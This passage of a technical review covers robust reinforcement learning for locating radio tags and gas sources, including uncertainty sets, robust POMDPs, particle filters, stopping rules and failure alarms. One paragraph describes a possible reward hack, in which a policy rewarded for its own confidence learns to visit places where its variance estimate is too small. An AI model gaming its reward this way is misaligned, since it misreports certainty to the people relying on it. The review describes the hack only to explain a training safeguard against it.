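Robustness can therefore either reduce or increase the number of samples needed for learning. Suppose γ is 0.99, which corresponds to planning about 100 steps ahead. A TV radius of 0.2 cuts the number of samples by a factor of 20. A χ² radius of 0.444, which has the same effect on the risky move, increases it by a factor of 45 to 68, again ignoring constants.

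Under TV, the worst case can send the agent to the worst state with probability 0.2 at every step, so the benefit of being in a good state lasts only about five steps. Values therefore differ between states by at most about 5 points, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem, and these smaller differences take less data to estimate. With χ² sets, however, a small error in the estimated nominal distribution can cause a much larger error in the worst-case value.

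The tag simulator comes close to this setting for its own site, because it can place a searcher in any surveyed cell and draw a reading. But these samples describe only the nominal environment and don't indicate how large the uncertainty set should be.

### A fixed dataset or a single run

With a fixed dataset, the learner can't collect more readings where it has few, so the data must already cover the states that matter in the worst case as well as those that matter in the nominal environment. For example, a survey of the main roads could be enough to train a policy that searches near them, but it would be a poor source for training one that must also work when unfavourable readings send the searcher into side streets.

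Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study learning from one long run under a fixed policy. In the October 2026 version of their analysis, the number of steps needed to estimate every Q-value within ε for a TV set is of the order of

1 / (μ · ε² · (1 − γ)³ · max(1 − γ, σ)) + t / (μ · (1 − γ))

Here μ is the long-term share of time that the run spends on its rarest combination of state and action, and t is the mixing time, roughly how long the run takes to stop depending on where it started. The required length is inversely proportional to μ, so it doubles when μ halves. An earlier bound for learning from one run, with χ² sets, grew with 1/μ⁹, so halving μ multiplied the bound by 512.

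The algorithm applies the TV worst case to the data it learns from. When the observed next state has a high value, the algorithm may replace it with a poor one before updating Q. It therefore doesn't need to estimate the transition probabilities. With 1,600 cells and five actions, it stores on the order of 8,000 numbers, compared with 12.8 million in a full transition table.

### When the worst case leads somewhere new

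Live interaction, in which the agent collects its own data in the nominal environment, is harder because the agent may never see the states that determine its worst-case performance. Suppose each run consists of up to 20 tosses of a fair coin. The first head ends the run with a reward of 2. Twenty tails in a row lead to a room with two doors, one with a reward of 1 and the other with no reward.

In the nominal environment, the agent reaches the room and sees the doors in about one run in a million. If the uncertainty set includes a model in which every toss lands tails, the agent reaches the room in every run under that model, so the robust value depends entirely on choosing the right door. A per-toss radius of 0.69 in KL, 1 in χ² or 0.5 in TV is large enough to include this model, and each is only a moderate departure from a fair coin.

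He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure this problem with the visitation ratio. For a policy π, let d(s) be the probability of being in state s at some step in the nominal environment, and q(s) the same probability in that policy's worst case. The ratio is

C = largest q(s) / d(s) over all policies, steps and states

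In the coin example, C is about a million. For TV sets, their algorithm needs on the order of C · S³ · A · H⁴ / ε² runs, where H is the horizon. They also prove that for any algorithm, some environment makes the total shortfall over K runs at least of the order of √(C · K), so better exploration can't remove the dependence on C. Their algorithm's shortfall grows with C and K in the same way. Some environments have C = 2^(2A), which makes the shortfall exponential in the number of actions.

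Earlier work on total-variation (TV) uncertainty sets avoided the problem by assuming fail states, which give zero reward and which the agent cannot leave. The worst case then moves the agent to a fail state, where its decisions make no difference, rather than to an unfamiliar state where they would matter.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, report results for χ² and KL sets with no assumption about C. The sample sizes are of the order of

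- χ²: H⁵ · (1 + σ) · S · A / ε²
- KL: H⁵ · e^(2H²) · S · A / (p · ε²)

where p is the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy. They argue that these two divergences avoid the difficulty with rarely visited states.

The coin example contradicts the χ² result. Every extra toss doubles the number of runs before the agent sees the doors, while H⁵ grows much more slowly, so the stated sample size is too small for long enough runs. The χ² result can't hold in every environment without some condition on coverage, which agrees with the lower bound from He, Liu and colleagues. The KL result is consistent with the example, but only because its stated sample size is so large. At a horizon of 10 moves, e^(2H²) is about 10⁸⁷.

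The experiments in this area are small. In one by He, Liu and colleagues, with five states and three steps, the ordinary policy's reward fell sharply as the environment changed, and all the robust policies outperformed it once the perturbation parameter exceeded 0.6. Robust policies also did better in most conditions on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes.

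Larger problems need an alternative to tables. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) assumes that d known features describe all transitions. Over K runs of H moves each, the method's average shortfall per run is of the order of d² · H² / √K, whatever the number of states. With 10 features and 500 moves, the formula falls to 10% of the maximum reward only after about 250 billion runs. The result shows that learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't provide a usable guarantee for a search.

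### Adversaries during training

Practical methods usually drop the formal uncertainty set and make training harder in some other way. *EPOpt* (2016) runs a policy in many simulated environments and updates it only on the worst fraction of the runs, such as the worst tenth. On simulated hopping and running robots, the resulting policies tolerated changes in body mass and friction better than policies trained with fixed settings. In a later comparison, Packer and colleagues found that EPOpt helped PPO but not A2C.

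A search team would have to decide whether to rank individual searches or whole towns when selecting the worst fraction. A single search can go badly because the town is hard, the start is far away or the readings are unlucky. Ranking individual searches would therefore fill the worst tenth with distant starts, even in easy towns. The team could better identify the hard towns by averaging each town's results over many searches, but this would require more simulation.

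*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) instead trains an opponent, a second policy that pushes the simulated robot and earns reward when the robot fails. The two policies train in turns. The resulting robots coped better with changed mass and friction, and also did better with no opponent present.

Later work found weaknesses in this approach. In 2020, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues reported that a robot trained against one opponent can overfit to that opponent's behavior, and that training against several helps. The same year, Zhang, Hu and Başar showed that alternating training can become unstable even for simple linear systems.

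The state-adversarial MDP, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, is closer to the search problem because its adversary corrupts what the agent observes. The adversary leaves the true state unchanged but may replace each observation with any other within a fixed distance. Zhang and colleagues penalized policies whose actions changed under such corruption, and the trained agents performed better under deliberate attacks in simulated control tasks and Atari games. A 2021 follow-up used reinforcement learning to train the adversary, which revealed weaknesses that earlier attacks had not. Agents with recurrent memory did better when they trained against this adversary.

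But this adversary is too powerful for a radio search. If it can change every reading by up to 10 dB in either direction, it can hide any difference of up to 20 dB between two cells. Averaging doesn't help, because the errors need not cancel. The adversary could erase the 4.8 dB trend between 1 km and 2 km from a tag in Bonn. A uniform shift, such as from a weaker tag, needs no adversarial training, because LoRaCompass's variation map already removes it.

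### A new site changes the readings rather than the moves

Most robust MDP theory assumes that the agent sees the true state and that the dynamics may change. In a tag search, the dynamics stay the same, since a step east moves the searcher east in every town, but the tag's position is hidden and the observation function differs from town to town. Treating the belief as the state doesn't solve this, because updating the belief with Bayes' rule requires the observation function.

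Applying the usual uncertainty sets to the readings is possible but wasteful. Suppose readings scatter normally by 6 dB, and a near cell averages 15 dB stronger than a far one at the training site. At a new site, all readings are 15 dB weaker. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the KL divergence is

(difference in means)² / (2 · 6²)

so the set for each cell needs a radius of about 3.1 to include the new site. But with that radius the near cell can also become 15 dB weaker while the far cell becomes 15 dB stronger, so that they swap places. A radius of only 0.78 is enough to move both averages to the midpoint, where the two cells look identical. A policy trained for the worst case would learn that the readings are worthless, and would be no better than a spiral.

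The problem is again that each cell has its own set. A better set would contain whole towns, each with one offset and one exponent that apply throughout the town.

A robust POMDP is a POMDP with an uncertainty set, and its solution depends on whether the worst case is fixed at the start or can change at every step. Suppose a searcher can enter a building through either of two gates, exactly one of which is locked, but doesn't know which. The reward for getting in is 10, and the penalty for trying a locked gate is 2. If the same gate stays locked throughout the search, the searcher can try one and then the other, for a total reward of at least 8. If the worst case can change at every step, whichever gate the searcher tries is locked at that moment, so the best robust policy is to try neither.

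The buildings at a search site don't move during a search, so the worst case should be a single site that stays fixed throughout, as in the first version.

### How much change can an existing policy tolerate?

The usual approach is to train a policy for a given uncertainty set. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead takes a finished policy and calculates the largest change in the observation function that it can tolerate. The user specifies an acceptable loss of value Δ, and the method finds the largest δ such that the policy loses no more than Δ when each observation probability changes by up to δ.

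A larger δ can never make the worst case better, so a computer can test δ = 0.5, keep the half of the range that contains the answer, and repeat. About 24 tests locate δ to within one part in ten million.

Kraske and colleagues solve two versions of the problem. In the sticky version, the changed observation function stays the same throughout, as it would at a fixed site. In the non-sticky version, it can depend on the history and so exploit the policy's current memory state. The non-sticky version takes polynomial time, while the sticky one can take exponential time. Because the non-sticky worst case is at least as bad, its δ is a safe underestimate for a fixed site. A team could compute the non-sticky δ first and attempt the sticky one only if the first is too pessimistic.

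For long searches, Kraske and colleagues' method is more informative than the coupling bound because it measures how much the particular policy loses, whereas the bound counts any changed reading as a lost search. It can handle problems with tens of thousands of states, but it requires the full nominal model. The policy must also be a finite-state controller, a rule with a fixed number of memory nodes, so a recurrent network would need conversion first. The method treats any reading that is impossible in the nominal model as impossible everywhere.

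### Training on the worst complete site

Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, train policies for a set of complete models, one of which is the real environment. They call this a hidden-model POMDP. If J(π; i) is the expected reward of policy π in model i, training looks for the policy that maximises

min over i of J(π; i)

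The model stays fixed during a run, as in the first version of the gate example. The definition lets models differ in their dynamics and rewards. It can also represent different observation functions if the state includes the latest reading, because the observation function is then part of the dynamics.

Their algorithm, rfPG, represents the policy as a finite-state controller with adjustable probabilities for its actions and memory updates. It repeats two steps:

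1. A verification program, PAYNT, finds the model in which the current policy does worst. It groups models that behave identically in a given state, so it doesn't have to check every model separately.
2. The algorithm takes ten gradient steps to improve the policy in that model.

Improving the policy in one model can make it worse in another, so progress isn't steady. rfPG keeps the best policy it finds before time runs out, but doesn't guarantee that it's the best possible.

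In a small example, an agent has to cross a grid with one obstacle, which may be in any of three positions. The agent can't see its own position, only whether the obstacle is in its current row, and wind sometimes pushes it south. A policy optimised for one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two cases. The rfPG policy uses two memory nodes to identify the obstacle's position, and its collision probability is at most about 2% in all three cases.

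Galesloot and colleagues then tested the methods on six larger problems, with a limit of one hour per method. They compared training for the average over ten randomly chosen models with training for the worst of the same ten, and tested each policy on the model in the full set where it performed worst. In the table, a score of 1 equals the result of rfPG trained with access to all the models, and higher is better.

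| Problem | Models | States | Trained for the average of ten | Trained for the worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, smaller set | 81 | 299 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | about 4,000 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | about 13,000 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles, larger set | about 12,000 | 380 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM (power management) | about 131,000 | 737 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

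Training for the worst of ten models did at least as well as training for their average in every problem. This is useful evidence because both methods used the same ten models for training and were tested mostly on new ones. The advantage was large only in the power-management problem; in three of the others it was 0.03 to 0.05.

Access to every model helped most in the three problems with thousands of models. In Avoid, access to every model did worse than either kind of training on ten models, probably because of the time limit, since gradient steps are slow with 13,000 states. Galesloot and colleagues don't test this explanation.

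A variant of rfPG chose a model at random in each round instead of searching for the worst one, which amounts to domain randomisation. It did nearly as well as rfPG in the Network problem, which has only 140 models, so random draws soon include the difficult ones. In the power-management problem, it did much worse and its results fluctuated strongly, because random draws from 131,000 models can miss the difficult ones for a long time.

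### What a tag search would demand of rfPG

The number of models is not the main obstacle to using rfPG for a tag search. On a 40 by 40 grid with ten signal levels, each model has 16,000 states, since the state must include the latest reading. If every possible tag cell in every town is its own model, 80 towns give 128,000 models. Galesloot and colleagues handled a similar number of states in one problem and a similar number of models in another.

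Observations and memory are harder. The searcher knows its position from GPS, so each observation is one of 16,000 combinations of cell and reading, whereas the test problems had at most 25 possible observations. A controller with two memory nodes would need 160,000 action probabilities, and two nodes can't store a map of earlier readings. The team would probably have to compress the history first, for instance into the direction in which the signal has been rising.

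In Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), Galesloot says the tests used simulated problems with discrete states and suggests neural networks as a way to scale up. A related method already trains recurrent networks on worst-case POMDPs.

The method also needs complete models, not just samples. For radio tags, each model requires either a dense survey or a propagation simulator that the team trusts. The method's worst-case guarantee applies only to sites in the set.

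### How cautious should the policy be?

A large robustness budget can make a policy short-sighted. With a TV set of radius σ at every step, the worst case can send the searcher to the worst state with probability σ each time. The advantage of being k moves from the tag, compared with being in the worst state, is then at most (γ · (1 − σ))^k of the advantage of being at the tag. With γ = 0.99 and a tag 20 moves away, the limits are:

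| TV radius σ | Largest share of the advantage left at 20 moves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 1% |

At a radius of 0.2, a policy has so little incentive to start moving towards a tag 2 km away that even a small immediate penalty would outweigh it. A radius that seems modest for a single move can therefore be far too large for a long search.

In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) found the same trade-off with a simulated hopping robot. Policies trained with small KL budgets failed when the researchers disturbed the robot's actions, observations or physical properties. Policies trained with large budgets were overcautious and earned less reward.

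Their remedy is to start with a small budget and raise it during training. The pace depends on the β from the KL formula, which measures how quickly the worst-case value falls as the budget grows. In the risky-move example, β is about 7.4, so raising the budget by 0.01 lowers the worst-case value by about 0.07. The algorithm raises the budget quickly while β is low, and raises it more slowly or even lowers it when β is high. Across several simulated control tasks with varying disturbances, the average return was 24.1% higher than with ordinary training and with fixed or hand-scheduled budgets.

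Increasing the budget gradually makes training more stable, but someone still has to choose the final budget. The value of β reflects how difficult the current set is for the policy, not how different the next town will be. Estimating that difference requires data from several real sites. A team that has surveyed only one town can train for the worst case around it, but would have to guess the radius.

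With several towns, the team can improve on a single radius by measuring which properties vary together, such as the exponent and the scatter, and building a set from plausible combinations of them. This set excludes towns where neighbouring cells swap signal levels for no physical reason, but still includes towns where every reading is 15 dB weaker. It may also be better to train for the worst tenth of these towns than for the single worst one, since one faulty survey could otherwise determine the whole policy.

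## Can a searcher track its own uncertainty and act on it?

A searcher may lack information about the source, or its policy may be unfit for the site. The searcher's belief measures its uncertainty about the source. It should gather readings while the belief is wide and can stop once the belief is narrow. To measure the policy's competence, researchers often train several networks separately and check how much they disagree. Most search systems track only uncertainty about the source, which can be low in a town unlike any the policy trained in, or high in a familiar one.

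### How a particle filter works

A belief over map cells needs one number per cell. If the source's strength, the wind and the spread of the gas are also unknown, every combination needs its own number. Seven unknowns with ten possible values each give ten million combinations. A particle filter instead keeps a few hundred or thousand complete guesses, called particles. It works as follows:

1. Draw N particles at random from the possible positions and settings, and give each a weight of 1/N.
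2. After each reading, multiply each particle's weight by the probability of that reading if the guess were right. Then rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Compute the effective sample size, ESS = 1 / Σ w². It equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.
4. If the ESS falls below a set share of N, resample: draw N particles from the current ones with probabilities equal to their weights, then reset all weights to 1/N. This copies heavy particles and removes most light ones.
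5. Shift the copies slightly so that they differ from one another.

An invented example with four particles shows how this can go wrong. The tag is at C, and for that position the model predicts a reading of −92 dBm in the searcher's cell. A wall reflects the signal, so five broadcasts in a row arrive at −80 dBm, 12 dB above the prediction. An error of that size is not unusual in a city, since readings in Bonn scattered by 9.9 dB. But the filter assumes independent errors with a standard deviation of 6 dB.

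| Particle | Predicted reading | Weight after one reading | Weight after five readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −80 dBm | 0.571 | 0.924 |
| B | −86 dBm | 0.346 | 0.076 |
| C (true position) | −92 dBm | 0.077 | 0.00004 |
| D | −98 dBm | 0.006 | almost 0 |

The ESS falls from 4 to 2.2 after one reading and to 1.2 after five. If the filter now resamples, C has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of surviving. If C is lost, later readings can't bring it back, because the filter only reweights the particles it still has. Resampling also returns the ESS to 4, although every particle is now probably a copy of A or B. The belief can therefore be wrong even when the ESS is high, because the ESS only measures how even the weights are.

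More particles help less than one might hope. With 2,000 particles, a region with 0.004% of the weight would keep 0.08 particles on average.

### Keeping other guesses alive

ATT-PFRL, the method of Shi and colleagues that lost little in their moved-region test, adds two safeguards to the filter. After resampling, it proposes a small random change to each particle. It accepts any change that fits all the readings so far better, and accepts a worse one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new fit to the old. These Metropolis–Hastings moves spread out identical particles without changing the filter's target distribution, but each proposal requires recalculating the fit over the whole search, so the computation grows as the search gets longer.

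The other safeguard, attention smoothing, shares some weight among particles with similar contents. To test the filter separately from the policy, Shi and colleagues ran different versions of the filter on the same readings from random walks. After 20 steps, the error was 5.2 m for the plain filter, 4.1 m with Metropolis–Hastings moves, 3.6 m with smoothing and 2.8 m with both. Computing time rose from 45 to 72 milliseconds.

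A simpler alternative is to mix the weights with a uniform distribution. In the four-particle example, mixing in 20% uniform weight raises C's weight from 0.00004 to 0.05, which gives it a 19% chance of surviving. With 20% mixing, searches stopped successfully under the method's own rule in 96% of ordinary tests and 92% of tests with moved sources, about the same as with attention, although Shi and colleagues argue that their results rule out such generic smoothing as an explanation for the benefit of attention. At 50% mixing, the rates fell to 85% and 78% because the filter was discarding too much real evidence.

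None of this helps if the initial guesses don't cover the true values. *Beyond Prior Limits* (2025) adds exploratory particles for this case. In a test with seven unknowns and 200 particles, raising their share from 10% to 60% cut the average final distance from 3.8 to 2.1. The entropy of the final belief rose from 5.5 to 8.7, so the filter was less certain even though its estimate was more accurate.

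### From a belief to a move

A policy network can't easily take 2,000 particles as input, so designers summarise them. ATT-PFRL's network receives the searcher's position, the latest reading, and the mean and standard deviation of each of seven unknowns: the source's two coordinates, its strength, two components of the wind, the diffusivity and a decay parameter. It then picks one of four directions.

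This summary loses the belief's shape. If half the particles lie 10 m to the west and half 10 m to the east, the mean is the searcher's own position, where there are no particles. CIG-RL, the gas-search method of Lee and colleagues, instead fits three bell-shaped clusters to the particles and gives the network their centres, widths and weights. These clusters can represent two or three separate possible locations, but they would still poorly describe the ring that a single radio reading produces.

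A searcher's belief can also determine its reward. ATT-PFRL receives a reward of 1 when the spread of its belief falls below a threshold and 0 otherwise, so computing the reward doesn't require the source's true position. The disadvantage is that it receives the same reward whether a confident belief is right or wrong.

### When to stop

ATT-PFRL's stopping rule comes from AGDC, a method for gas searches that Shi, Wen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Autonomous Goal Detection and Cessation in Reinforcement Learning*. AGDC assumes that the searcher can directly measure everything except the source's location. ATT-PFRL estimates the other quantities too, and stops when the largest standard deviation in its belief falls below a threshold ζ.

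Shi and colleagues varied ζ after training on temperature fields, leaving the policy and filter unchanged. A stop is false if the estimate is more than 1 m from the source.

| Threshold ζ | Searches that stopped | Estimate within 1 m | False stops | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 96% | 2% | 31 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 92% | 8% | 22 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 81% | 21% | 16 |
| 1.0 | 99% | 75% | 28% | 14 |

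Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 adds nine steps on average and removes three-quarters of the false stops. This is worthwhile if a step takes seconds and a false stop sends a repair crew to the wrong pipe. The figures are uncertain by a few percentage points, since correct estimates and false stops add up to 103% in the last row.

With ζ fixed at 0.5, false stops rose from 8% to 11% when the sources were in a region not used in training, and to 14% when the source jumped to a new place after 15 steps. A threshold chosen under training conditions therefore doesn't guarantee the same error rate elsewhere. These tests are favourable because the filter and the simulator use the same plume formula.

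Shi and colleagues report that the belief's spread correlates with the true error at −0.69 to −0.81, and conclude that the spread is a reliable guide to accuracy. By their definitions, the correlation should be positive if the spread is useful, because a narrower belief should come with a smaller error. They may have reversed a sign, but the correlations as printed contradict their conclusion.

### Three ways to divide the work

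Systems from 2026 differ in how much they learn and how much they calculate. *Distill-Belief* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a particle filter in training and replaces it with a network afterwards. CIG-RL keeps the filter and learns only the moves. *Information-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Gas Source Localization using sUAS* (Giri, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a hand-written planner for a small drone with a learned policy that explores.

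| | Distill-Belief | CIG-RL | Gas-search drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learns | A summary of the belief, and the moves | The moves | An exploratory velocity |
| What it computes by rule in use | When to stop | The belief, and when to stop | Source estimates, the planned route, the blend of planner and policy, and collision avoidance |
| Test conditions | Seven kinds of field, up to four sources, obstacles | High noise in a 60 by 60 m area | Turbulent wind, obstacles, moving sources |
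| Tried outside simulation | No | Yes, 20 searches in a gym | No |

Distill-Belief's student network learns to reproduce the mean and variance of the filter's belief, and its running time doesn't depend on the number of particles. The reward during training is the KL divergence between the filter's weights before and after each reading. Shi and colleagues deliberately don't compute this reward from the student's belief, because a policy rewarded for the student's confidence could learn to visit places where its variance estimate is too small, a form of reward hacking. When they used the student's belief instead, performance and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell.

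That protects training, but the decision to stop still depends on the student. At a new site, the student may summarise the readings badly even if the plume formula is correct, so replacing the filter adds another component that domain shift can affect. The student also represents the belief as a single peak, which is a poor fit when there are several sources. Its reported success rate fell from 95% with one source to 77% with two and 61% with four.

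"Success" in these tests means only that the stopping rule fired in time. More seriously, Distill-Belief's success rates in the main results match those published for ATT-PFRL in all seven fields, and the rates of three competing methods match those published for three differently named AGDC variants. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce so many identical numbers, so the comparison deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

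CIG-RL has the best evidence from outside simulation. Its reward for each step is the expected information gain minus a penalty, which is the distance to the estimated source divided by the belief's spread. The policy therefore gathers information while the spread is large and is rewarded more for approaching the estimate as the belief narrows. Removing the spread from this formula lengthened the average successful search from 80 to 89 m at the lower noise level.

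Lee and colleagues then released carbon dioxide in an 8 by 8 m gym with open windows. CIG-RL located the leak to within 0.5 m in all ten trials of one layout and nine of ten in a harder one, while infotaxis succeeded in seven and six. Real air doesn't follow the filter's plume formula exactly, so the trials show that a rough formula can be good enough in a small room, but they don't establish a precise success rate. CIG-RL chose each move in about 83 milliseconds, against 420 for infotaxis, but this saved little time because each measurement followed a 5-second pause.

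Giri and colleagues simulate a drone in a space 256 m long. Its planner assumes that the current estimate of the source's location is right and sends the drone to positions where a reading would depend most strongly on that location. If the estimate is wrong, the drone gathers readings around the wrong place and never gets the ones that would correct it. The learned policy is meant to break this cycle.

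The planner alone succeeded in 30% of searches, and adding a particle filter and a check for poor fit raised this only to 32%. With the learned policy, success was 79% for both fixed and moving sources. A search succeeded if the drone came within 5 m of the source's true position, which a real drone can't check, so the test doesn't include the decision to stop. The percentages can't be shares of the stated 100 searches, since several aren't whole numbers. They may leave out searches in which the drone never detected the gas.

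### Confident and wrong

The main weakness of a belief is that it depends on the observation function. In the four-particle example, each further reading at −80 dBm multiplies the odds of A over C by about 7, so the searcher becomes more certain as it collects misleading evidence. A rule that stops the searcher when its belief is narrow would then stop it in the wrong place. In their turbulence study, Heinonen and colleagues saw that modeling successive readings as independent was enough to trap searchers in sharply peaked false beliefs.

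Distill-Belief's stopping rule comes with a bound on the probability of a large location error, calculated from the belief itself. If the belief's spread is s, the probability that the error is at least δ is at most (s/δ)². A spread of 0.5 m therefore limits the calculated chance of an error of 1 m or more to 25%. The bound does not account for errors in the observation function.

Jin, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a wrong model more directly in *Mapping the Wind to Find the Source*. They tested a hand-written gas-search system in four simulated rooms of 10 by 4 m and compared several plume models on the same robot path. A formula that assumes one wind for the whole room did well in an empty room with steady airflow but got worse when obstacles and several air inlets made the wind vary. A neural network trained on 200 simulated layouts also got worse in rooms unlike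 those layouts, so learning the observation function from examples doesn't remove domain shift.

When the belief also chose the route, the wrong models repeatedly sent the robot to the wrong part of the room.

### Making the belief less fragile

One response is to include the signal's unknown properties in every particle. For a radio tag, each particle could contain a position, a path loss exponent and a transmit power. One reading would then support both a distant tag in open ground and a near one in a built-up area, until further readings separated them. This protects against wrong parameter values but not against a wrong formula. For example, no choice of exponent can reproduce a reflection from a particular wall. Covering the extra unknowns also takes more particles.

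A searcher can cancel some unknowns instead of estimating them. Jin and colleagues subtract the mean from the gas readings collected so far and divide by their standard deviation, then do the same with the predicted readings for each possible source. This removes the effects of the source's strength and the sensor's scale and offset, so the sensor needs no calibration. Like LoRaCompass's variation map, the method compares patterns rather than levels, but it needs enough readings to form a pattern.

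Another option is to flatten the likelihood so that each reading changes the weights less. If the filter in the four-particle example assumed errors of 12 dB instead of 6 dB, C would keep 5% of the weight after five readings rather than 0.004%. But when the original model is right, the searcher needs four times as many readings to reach the same confidence.

Jin and colleagues limit this cost by flattening the likelihood only where the wind is poorly known. Their robot builds a wind map as it drives and scores each possible source by

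exp(−D / (2 · (2.5 + e^(−W))))

D is the sum of squared differences between the measured and predicted patterns, and W measures how many wind readings the robot has taken near that possible source. With D = 20, a source in an unvisited area scores 0.057 and one in a well-measured area scores 0.018, so the unvisited one keeps about three times as much weight. Ten wind readings taken 0.3 m from a possible source remove more than 99% of the allowance for unvisited areas.

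On a fixed path that covered the whole room, this adjustment improved the results only slightly. It helped more when the robot used its belief to choose the route, because it kept the robot from ruling out unexplored areas too early, and it gave the most consistent success rates across the four rooms. The complete system travelled less than half as far as a robot sweeping the whole room. The adjustment can lengthen searches that find the right area early, because the robot keeps considering alternatives. It deals only with missing wind measurements, not with other errors in the model.

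A searcher can also check whether its readings still fit its current estimate. Giri and colleagues use KL divergence to compare the recent sequence of readings with the sequence the estimate predicts. Control shifts gradually from the planner to the learned policy as the mismatch grows, and also shifts when the drone is close to the estimated source or hasn't detected gas for a while. Adding the check to the planner alone helped only a little, which suggests that detecting a bad estimate is of little use unless the searcher has a good way to respond. They don't test the learned policy without the check, so it is unclear how much the policy contributes on its own.

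Such a check can't catch every error. In the four-particle example, A predicts exactly −80 dBm, so all five misleading readings fit it. The mismatch appears only after the searcher moves to cells where A predicts the wrong level. Therefore, before stopping, a searcher should take a few readings from places where the leading guess and the alternatives predict different values.

### Do several networks agree?

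An ensemble can give some evidence of whether the policy chooses sensible moves, which a particle filter doesn't. Researchers train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights. The networks usually give similar answers in familiar situations, because the training data determine those answers, but their answers may differ elsewhere. The spread of the answers is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

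*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether ensembles prevent serious mistakes in new environments. In a small grid world, the agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. A single DQN still stepped on lava in some new grids after training on 1,000 others. Averaging the value estimates of nine networks reduced these failures considerably.

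The same idea didn't work in CoinRun, a platform game with lava pits. Ensembles of five PPO policies fell into the lava about as often as single policies. Kenton and colleagues suspect the delay between mistake and failure. In the grid, the fatal move comes one step before the lava, but in CoinRun the player jumps, can't change course in the air, and lands in the lava several steps later.

The ensemble was still useful for predicting failures. Kenton and colleagues predicted them from a weighted sum of the mean and standard deviation of the five networks' value estimates. After training on ten levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions of failure one step ahead. It helped less when predicting failures within ten steps or after training on more levels. They propose that an agent ask a human to intervene when it predicts a failure.

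For a search, this suggests using an ensemble to check the decision to stop, which is a single action with an immediate consequence. Slow drift away from the source would be harder to predict. Suppose 8% of stops are false, and the check flags 80% of false stops and 20% of correct ones. Of 100 stops, it would flag about 6 false and 18 correct ones, so if each flag calls a person, about three in four calls would be unnecessary. That may be acceptable if the person only has to look around the spot, but not if each call requires a helicopter.

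Ensembles can also fail to detect a domain shift. Five networks trained at one site from different starting weights could all learn to stop at the same signal level, and they would still agree at a site where that level is misleading. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that a policy will transfer.

Behaviour over time offers another signal. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), splits failure detection into two complementary parts, partly because a policy that keeps giving the same output can leave a robot stalled or drifting. A searcher could count repeated visits, as LoRaCompass's exploration bonus does, and ask for help when the count gets too high.

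### Alarms with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold for a warning score. Suppose a team records the highest risk score in each of 19 successful runs. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. An alarm set at the second-highest recorded score then has at most a 2 in 20 chance, or 10%, of going off during that run. This limit holds for any score, even one from a badly trained network.

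The guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs but doesn't limit missed failures, so even a score that is useless for detecting failure can have a valid threshold. The guarantee also no longer holds when the new runs differ systematically from the calibration runs, because the new score is then not equally likely to take every rank among the calibration scores.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with robot arms that act on camera images and spoken-style instructions. A small network reads the policy's internal activations and estimates the risk of failure at every step, and an alarm goes off when the estimate crosses a conformal threshold. To prepare for new conditions, the researchers reran the policy with distracting objects and reworded instructions, then used these runs to train the network and set the threshold.

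This improved detection, but the results on real robots were modest. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught.

| Robot policy | Ordinary training and calibration | With altered runs | Alarm in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With π0, both detectors scored lower than predicting failure every time, which does well on this measure because more than half the runs failed. An alarm in every run would be useless in practice, but the comparison shows how much the detectors could still improve. Altering the calibration runs also doesn't restore the formal guarantee. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that they don't assume the altered and original runs are interchangeable, and aim only to make the altered runs resemble the conditions expected in use.

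### What tracking uncertainty requires

A searcher needs a usable signal model to maintain a belief about where the source is. For gas and radiation, a formula with a few unknowns may be enough, at least in simple surroundings. Modelling the signal from radio tags in towns is much harder. The ranging method in He and colleagues' tests hardly ever found the tag. A particle filter with realistic scatter would probably do better, especially if it gave repeated readings from one cell little more weight than a single reading, but it would still lack a map of the reflections.

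The computing time available depends on the search. A tag that broadcasts every two minutes leaves ample time for even a very large filter. The simulated gas-search drone chooses a velocity every 0.1 seconds, and CIG-RL's 83 milliseconds of computation would use most of that interval. Jin and colleagues' method takes 160 milliseconds on a laptop processor to predict the gas pattern for 400 possible source positions. Replacing the filter with a network makes sense for a fast drone but has little benefit for a volunteer on foot.

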